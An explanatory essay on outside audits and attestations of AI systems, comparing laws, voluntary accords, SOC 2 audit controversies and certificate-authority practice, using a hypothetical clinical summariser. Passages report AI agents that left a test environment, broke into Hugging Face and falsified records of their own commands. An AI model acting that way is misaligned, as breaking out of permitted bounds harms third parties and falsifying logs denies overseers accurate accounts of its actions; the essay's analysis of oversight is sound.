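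Companies can also obtain certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. A certificate can help a supplier pass a customer's checks, but as Saparning points out, it shows that a company followed the right procedures, not that a particular system is fit for a particular use. For example, Thorne & Pell might find that Alder Labs had a thorough process for approving changes to Heron 2, but the model could still leave out blood thinners.

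### What the law requires

Most AI laws so far require developers to publish or report something themselves.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Outside attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforced since 2 August 2026 | Document the model; manage serious risks if it is among the most advanced | No, but the Commission can test models |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Assess and reduce serious risks | Yes, with two exemptions |
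| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Meet safety and quality requirements | For some systems |
| California's frontier model law | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents | No |
| New York's frontier model law | Starts in January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents | No |
| EU, Californian and Chinese rules on AI-made media | In force, with more Californian duties from 2027 | Mark or label the media | No |
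| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, among other steps | Yes, but with no date for completing an audit |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The most advanced developers must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict access to the model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

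The Commission's AI Office has begun to use these powers, sending developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can also evaluate a model itself. Such an evaluation would be independent, but it happens only when the office decides to investigate, so buyers couldn't look one up for every model as they could a certificate.

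The code of practice comes closer to requiring attestations. It is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act in another way. Under its safety chapter, qualified independent evaluators must assess the most advanced models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exemptions, one for a model already proven as safe as a comparable one and one for a developer that can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators are supposed to get deep access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

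The code, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A testing company that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that definition. The public may not see the evaluator's report, since the code has developers publish their own summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce risk, and lets them remove sensitive details. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter might still shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide.

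The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of most stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance. Outside bodies will assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Heron 2 would need an outside assessment only if it counted as a medical device that already requires one, and a program that only summarises notes might not.

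The two American state laws rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies most of its duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. An earlier Californian bill would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

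### Laws that create gatekeepers

Rules on AI-made media go further in one respect, because some of them tell platforms what to do with a file's record.

In the EU, companies whose systems generate images, video, audio or text must put a machine-readable mark on the output. The rule has covered new systems since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must also label it visibly. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. One of them, OpenAI, uses both Content Credentials and the SynthID watermark.

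Since August 2026, California has required large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio. From January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in a standard format, show users that it exists and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly stripping it out. This addresses the failure that The Washington Post found on all eight platforms it tested. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer a generator that leaves out the required disclosures. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must let users add provenance data to what they capture.

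China's rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, platforms must mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but a platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated. App stores must also check how an AI app labels its output before accepting the app.

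A platform that obeys these laws doesn't have to worry about users moving to or from stricter rivals, because its rivals have the same duties. Browser makers never had this legal help with HTTPS. But these marks are all provenance attestations, made by the AI system or the camera itself, and the laws don't treat test results or audits the same way.

### An auditor by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.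 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do. By 31 December, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

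Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to have the standards those auditors would check, and the standards are the companies' own. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways". That gives auditors something specific to examine, but two auditors could test for it very differently and both meet the deadline.

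Companies have made similar promises before. In the White House's 2023 *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, seven of them agreed to safety testing carried out "in part" by independent experts. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that the commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account. The 2026 accord improves on this by setting a date that outsiders can check. In January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to other companies' models as well as their own, are not among the six.

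### Should outside checks be compulsory?

A developer that pays for an honest audit may have to publish bad news while its rivals stay silent. Requiring audits of every developer removes that disadvantage. A legal duty also gives auditors a reason to hire and train people. The European think tank interface argued for outside assessment by default in the EU code, partly because new evaluation organisations need that certainty to enter the market. Its proposal would have exempted a developer only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, supported outside evaluation as a way to build trust in the results.

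An incident in July 2026 shows the weakness of relying on companies' own reports. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, but the five days start only when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement.

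Requiring audits doesn't guarantee that they happen. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether it covers their software, so the study couldn't determine how many of the rest were breaking it. Job applicants also get no warning, from their browser or anything else, when an audit is missing.

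Requirements can also keep a test in use after it stops being informative. A law passed in 2024 could reasonably have required scores on SWE-bench Verified, and developers would still be reporting them long after OpenAI had explained why the scores no longer meant much. The EU code avoids this by setting general standards for evaluations, such as large enough samples and reproducible results, instead of requiring specific tests. But that flexibility lets a developer argue that almost any reasonable method is good enough. A compromise would be rules that an expert body can revise, as the CA/Browser Forum has done with the maximum lifetime of certificates.

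Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU already demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's changes only delayed the requirements. White & Case likewise advises businesses that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work. If the technical standards are late again, companies could have to pay for assessments against unfinished rules.

A $450,000 audit would take less than 0.05 percent of revenue from a developer earning $1 billion, but more than a fifth from one earning $2 million. Large companies might welcome a duty that their smaller competitors couldn't afford. California's revenue threshold spares small developers most of this cost, but it would also spare Alder Labs, whose model could hurt patients however little the company earned. The EU's high-risk rules fit the danger better because they depend mainly on what a system is for, and they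 give small companies simpler paperwork and lower penalties. Alder Labs would still have to pay for any outside assessment its product needed.

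## What happens when an attester fails or a mark is misread

Once Thorne & Pell has certified Heron 2, the hospital's insurer will probably stop sending its own expert to look at the model. That saves everyone money if the audit was sound, but if it wasn't, the insurer has given up its own check without a sound one to replace it. Even an accurate certificate can do harm if people think it covers more than it does.

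### Reports that companies may not have earned

Many software companies show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well the company protects data. In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged that Delve, a US start-up that helps companies get these reports, produced false evidence and drafted auditors' conclusions for them. The group also alleged that the auditors were "certification mills" that rubber-stamped the results (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*).

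Delve denies this. According to TechInformed, the company says that it doesn't carry out audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that Delve describes the allegedly pre-filled evidence as standard templates. Four days after its first reply, Delve offered customers free repeat audits.

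The accusers were former customers who had compared notes and obtained a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, they claimed that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, with only the name and logo changed. A customer who had seen only one report would have had nothing to compare it with.

Delve had handled certification for LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests to different AI models. LiteLLM announced at the end of March that it would get certified again. Its customers had also relied on the earlier certificates, and IANS Research warns that companies that rely on flawed certificates may be liable.

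The same profession is now moving into AI. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that created SOC 2, launched a certification for AI systems and agents with the AI Underwriting Company (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Four months earlier, Kelly (2026) had warned company directors in *Boardroom* about firms selling cheap, easy SOC audits. If buyers of AI certificates also shop for the lowest price and the quickest pass, careful auditors will lose business to careless ones.

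### Who pays the auditor and who lets the auditor in

Certificate authorities (CAs) have had this problem for years. Hurst writes on Unmitigated Risk that a CA auditor's product is "a clean seal" and that the auditor has an incentive to keep the client. The auditor usually checks only a sample of transactions, drawn from evidence that the CA supplies. Some audits have used a version of the industry's rules that was more than a year out of date.

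Browser makers can punish an auditor as well as a CA. In 2016, after WoSign had backdated certificates, Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong firm, which had audited WoSign. Any CA that used the firm then had to switch auditors to stay in Firefox.

Stopping AI developers from paying their evaluators is an obvious but incomplete remedy, because a developer can have considerable influence without paying. The 2026 work of METR, a research nonprofit, is an example. METR already takes no money from AI companies and doesn't accept donations from employees of the leading ones.

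After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose which dates and questions they could investigate, and could remove any non-public information from their published report. It limited that report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had over 100.

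They also write that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI was generous in other ways. When the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. Platformer notes that it had no legal duty to publish this much detail.

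The investigators faced another problem that a CA's auditor doesn't. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts examined, they had falsified parts of the record by making it look as though they had run a different command. All the falsification the researchers found was small in scale. But an auditor of Alder Labs could receive false evidence even if everyone at the company was honest.

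METR had more freedom in a pilot earlier in the year, when it assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies couldn't veto the public report, but could drop out silently at any time before they approved the use of their private information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

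### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 this dependence became part of a public dispute, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

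OpenAI says an investigation found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

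The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked it to. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The letter also warns that OpenAI could use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

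Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. A company can have good reasons to discipline people who mishandle secrets, and an employee who serves as an evaluator's contact handles many secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is right, employees elsewhere may now be more cautious about what they tell an auditor. CA auditors also rely on the client's staff, but a CA must be audited for browsers to keep trusting it. OpenAI could decline to invite METR back.

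The table compares the two systems, with Thorne & Pell standing in for a commercial AI auditor.

| | A CA | A CA's auditor | METR's investigation at OpenAI | Thorne & Pell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays?** | Site owners, or sponsors in the case of Let's Encrypt | The CA | METR's funders, with free model access from OpenAI | Alder Labs |
| **What can it see?** | Everything it needs to check control of a domain | Samples of the CA's evidence | Staff, and the records OpenAI shared | Whatever the contract allows |
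| **Who would notice a mistake?** | The domain's owner | Browser makers and researchers, often after certificates go wrong | People inside OpenAI | Possibly nobody until patients come to harm |
| **Who could remove it?** | Browser makers | Browser makers | OpenAI | Alder Labs, by hiring another firm |

In the last two columns, the company being examined has the most power to replace its examiner. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that inspects the auditors of US public companies. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Losing accreditation would then harm an auditor more than losing a client. But these measures would not guarantee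 auditors access unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required the audit.

### What a public log of evaluations would record

A log of AI evaluations could use the same append-only design as Certificate Transparency, with an entry before each test as well as after it. Here is how the log might look for Heron 2:

| Date | Who adds the entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Marlow Testing | Plans one run of 500 records on the 4 May version |
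| 11 May | Marlow Testing | Nine summaries left out a drug |
| 20 May | Marlow Testing | Plans a run on 500 children's records |
| 2 June | Alder Labs | Releases a new version with a different fingerprint |
| 30 June | Thorne & Pell | The new version meets the national standard |
| 14 August | Marlow Testing | Withdraws the 11 May result because the test records have leaked |

The hospital's purchasing manager could learn three things from this without any access to Alder Labs. The children's test has no result, so either Marlow never ran it or somebody decided not to publish the result. Marlow's test and Thorne & Pell's audit covered different versions of the model, which Alder Labs' brochure might not mention. The manager would also know to ignore the nine omissions, even if the brochure still quoted them.

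Some evidence from medicine suggests that registering tests in advance changes the results that get reported. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by one US institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure beforehand, only two did. Other things also changed over those years, such as the quality of ordinary treatment, but the end of selective reporting probably played a part.

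Alder Labs could still practise on similar records in private and commission Marlow only once the scores looked good. The log also needs a gatekeeper to make laboratories register their tests. A leaderboard or a group of hospitals could do this by refusing results that had no earlier entry, as browsers refuse certificates without log promises. Some tests, such as those of whether a model helps with biological weapons, are too sensitive to describe in public. The laboratory could instead log a fingerprint of a sealed plan and show the plan to a regulator.

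A log would also have made the silent exits in METR's pilot impossible, because it would have listed each company at the start. But some of the four companies might not have agreed to take part on those terms.

### Why outsiders can't spot a false safety judgement

If a CA issues a certificate for bank.example to an impostor, the bank can recognise the mistake from the log entry alone, because it knows whether it asked for a certificate. Every domain owner can make the same check and has a strong reason to complain.

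"Heron 2 meets the national standard" has no such owner. The entry looks the same whether Thorne & Pell spent three months on the audit or an afternoon. Alder Labs knows more about the model than anyone, but doesn't want to challenge a favourable verdict. Patients have the strongest reason to complain, but they can't see the evidence. Even someone with all the evidence might disagree with the auditor but be unable to show that the conclusion was false.

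A log could still reveal suspicious patterns across many audits. If the Delve allegations are true, a public collection of the reports would have let anyone with a text-comparison program find the identical paragraphs. Audit reports often share standard wording, so a match would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of misconduct.

Pass rates could help too. Suppose one developer in ten fails to meet the standard, and Thorne & Pell has passed 50 in a row. If its clients are typical, a careful auditor would have only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, chance of doing that. But auditors often let clients fix problems before they sign, so nearly all final reports may be favourable even when the auditor is careful. The log would have to record the auditor's initial findings as well as the final verdict, so that an auditor that never finds anything to fix would stand out.

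### When a camera or a model loses its attestation

Nikon's experience with Content Credentials shows how an attester's mistake can affect honest users. Nikon added the feature to its Z6III camera in August 2025, and a photographer, Adam Horshack, soon found that he could get the camera to sign pictures it hadn't taken. The camera's multiple exposure mode lets a photographer combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. Horshack put an unsigned image on the card, and the camera signed the combined picture as one it had taken. He got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane this way.

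Nikon suspended the service and in September revoked the certificates it had issued. The revocation also covered genuine photographs, because their signatures did not distinguish them from fakes made this way. An expert could still examine the original files, but a newspaper that had planned to rely on the signature could no longer do so.

Outsiders caught the flaw quickly because anyone could buy the camera and try it. A customer who wanted to test Thorne & Pell's judgement would need to repeat the audit.

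Withdrawing an attestation from a model in daily use is harder than withdrawing one from a photograph. A website can replace a certificate in minutes, but the hospital may have nothing to replace Heron 2 with. If the hospital's software shut the model down as soon as Thorne & Pell withdrew the certificate, doctors could lose their summaries in the middle of a night shift, but if it kept the model running anyway, withdrawing the certificate would serve little purpose.

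How the hospital should respond to a withdrawal depends on the reason for it. If someone has tampered with the model, the hospital should stop using it at once. If Thorne & Pell has lost its accreditation over another client's audit, Heron 2 may be as safe as before. The hospital could keep using it for a few weeks, with a pharmacist checking the summaries, while Alder Labs found a new auditor. Chrome did something similar when it let Entrust's existing certificates expire instead of rejecting them all on the same day. The notice of withdrawal therefore has to include a reason that software can read, and the hospital has to decide beforehand what to do in each case.

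The hospital also has to learn of the withdrawal. If it runs Heron 2 on its own computers, it will find out only if its software regularly checks for withdrawals. Browsers have had trouble with this kind of check, which is one reason certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. If a problem arises at a random moment, a 90-day attestation has an average of 45 days left before it expires, compared with three and a half days for a seven-day attestation.

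A $450,000 audit is too expensive to repeat every week, but Thorne & Pell could sign a short weekly statement confirming that the last audit was still valid. The hospital's software could then refuse a model whose latest statement was more than seven days old. The statement would cost almost nothing, but it would be worth little unless the auditor had checked for changes before signing.

Thorne & Pell might also be slow to withdraw its own certificate, because doing so would upset a client and suggest that the firm had made a mistake. Google can block a CA's keys without the CA's consent, and an accreditation body for AI auditors would need a similar power.

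### What people thought the padlock meant

Browsers showed a padlock to indicate an encrypted connection to the domain in the address bar, but many visitors thought it meant that the site was honest. In a 2017 survey by the security company PhishLabs, more than 80 percent of respondents thought the green padlock showed that a site was legitimate or safe. Google found in 2021 that only 11 percent of participants in a study understood the padlock's precise meaning. Not all of the others were at risk, because someone who can't define the padlock won't necessarily trust a fraudster. In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with an icon that suggests settings.

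Fraudsters got certificates too. According to figures from PhishLabs and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, the share of phishing sites using HTTPS rose from about a quarter in late 2017 to 49 percent a year later and 84 percent in late 2020.

These figures are more informative when compared with ordinary browsing, though people quote them as a failure of free certificates. In October 2017, when 64 percent of Chrome's page loads on Android used HTTPS, a padlock was about two and a half times as common in ordinary browsing as on phishing sites. By late 2020, with HTTPS at 95 percent or more, the ratio was only about 1.1. (Both ratios are rough, because they compare page loads with sites.) The padlock was never meant as a sign of honesty, but it was weak evidence of it while few fraudsters had bothered to get one. That evidence disappeared as HTTPS became the default. Similarly,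 a signature on an AI model might suggest a careful publisher while few people sign, but it would probably reveal almost nothing about the publisher once everyone does.

Extended validation was meant to help people spot fake sites by putting a verified company's name beside the padlock. In *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007), Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested the display with 27 people and found that it didn't help them. Participants who had read the browser's help page about the display were more likely to accept both real and fake sites as genuine.

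That was a small laboratory study. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) had data from millions of browsing sessions for *The Web's Identity Crisis*. They hid the company name from some Chrome users and found little sign that hiding it made people more cautious about entering passwords or payment details. Aas and colleagues note that research of this kind led browser makers to drop the display.

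The security researcher Ian Carroll showed in 2017 that even a visitor who noticed the name could draw the wrong conclusion. He registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky for $100 and bought an extended validation certificate for $77. Safari showed his site under the same name as the well-known payments company, which is registered in Delaware. The CA had verified his company correctly, but a visitor would have needed to know that two companies in different states can have the same name.

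Marketers, like the public, can misread a mark. CAs that pass their audits can display a seal, and Hurst complains on Unmitigated Risk that some marketing presents it as a "gold seal" when it shows only that a CA has met the minimum requirements for taking part.

### Experiments with labels on news and AI images

Labels can also change what people believe about items that don't have one. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones, and asked which they would consider sharing. The warnings made people less willing to share the headlines that had them, but more willing to share the false headlines that didn't.

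| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| No labels at all | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines and "verified" on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When some true headlines also had a label, participants could no longer assume that someone had checked and approved everything else.

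AI labels seem to have a similar effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the US and Europe for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images, as intended, but also less likely to believe true ones. Labeling AI images also made people find false claims more credible when they came with real photographs.

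It would be reasonable to trust unlabelled pictures slightly more as photographs. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of them, the rate that Indicator found in 2025. Of the 90 unlabelled pictures, 70 came from a camera, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is a photograph rises from 70 to 78 percent. However, the labelling has no bearing on whether a caption is true. A real photograph of last year's flood can accompany a false claim about this year's, and the participants had no good reason to trust such claims more.

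Content Credentials have had fewer tests. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media posts to 595 people in the US and UK, with details of how each image or video was made. The details often made people trust deceptive media less, especially when they showed that an image combined several others. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, people also lost trust in honest media. Nikon's revocation could have caused the same loss of trust in honest photographers' work.

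### Would narrower wording help?

A defender of attestations can reply that these are design problems. If a mark states exactly what somebody checked, people will be less likely to misread it. If software marks only what is missing, as Chrome now does, there is no badge to mistake for general approval.

There is some evidence that careful wording can prevent misreadings. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), a study of nearly 5,000 people, found that the label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, whether or not AI had written them. This happened because participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision, and telling them that AI had played a smaller part changed their reaction. So an explanation can correct a misreading, at least when people see it right beside the label.

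In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested several labels on social media posts with 7,579 Americans. Some labels described only how the image was made, while others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, including those that had nothing to do with whether the claim was true.

Precise wording should work better for professionals than for patients. The hospital's insurer can read "Thorne & Pell examined the 2 June version of Heron 2, for summarising adult patients' notes, on 30 June" and ask about the children's ward. A patient will probably see only a badge on the hospital's website, because the marketing staff will have shortened the sentence. A rule about the wording of certificates can't prevent that unless it also covers advertising. Bramwell reports that the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company describe their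 certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of AI's business risk. The word "comprehensive" could easily lead a buyer who forgets "business" to take the certification as a verdict on safety.

Chrome now flags sites without HTTPS instead of showing a padlock on sites that have it. A fraudulent site with a certificate therefore gets neither a reassuring symbol nor a warning from the HTTPS check, and it looks as normal as the bank's. Dropping the padlock removed a source of false comfort, but visitors still need other protection against fraud, such as the lists of known phishing sites that browsers also check. Similarly, if download software warned only about unsigned models, a signed but dangerous one would look ordinary, and the hospital would still need someone to test it.

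Marking photos that lack Content Credentials isn't yet practical, because most honest photos have none. For now, platforms mostly label the AI images they can identify, with the side effects that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found. The headline experiment suggests a compromise: labelling some verified photographs as well as AI images, so viewers can see that an unlabelled picture is one nobody has checked. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works in an ordinary social media feed, where people scroll past a picture in a second or two.
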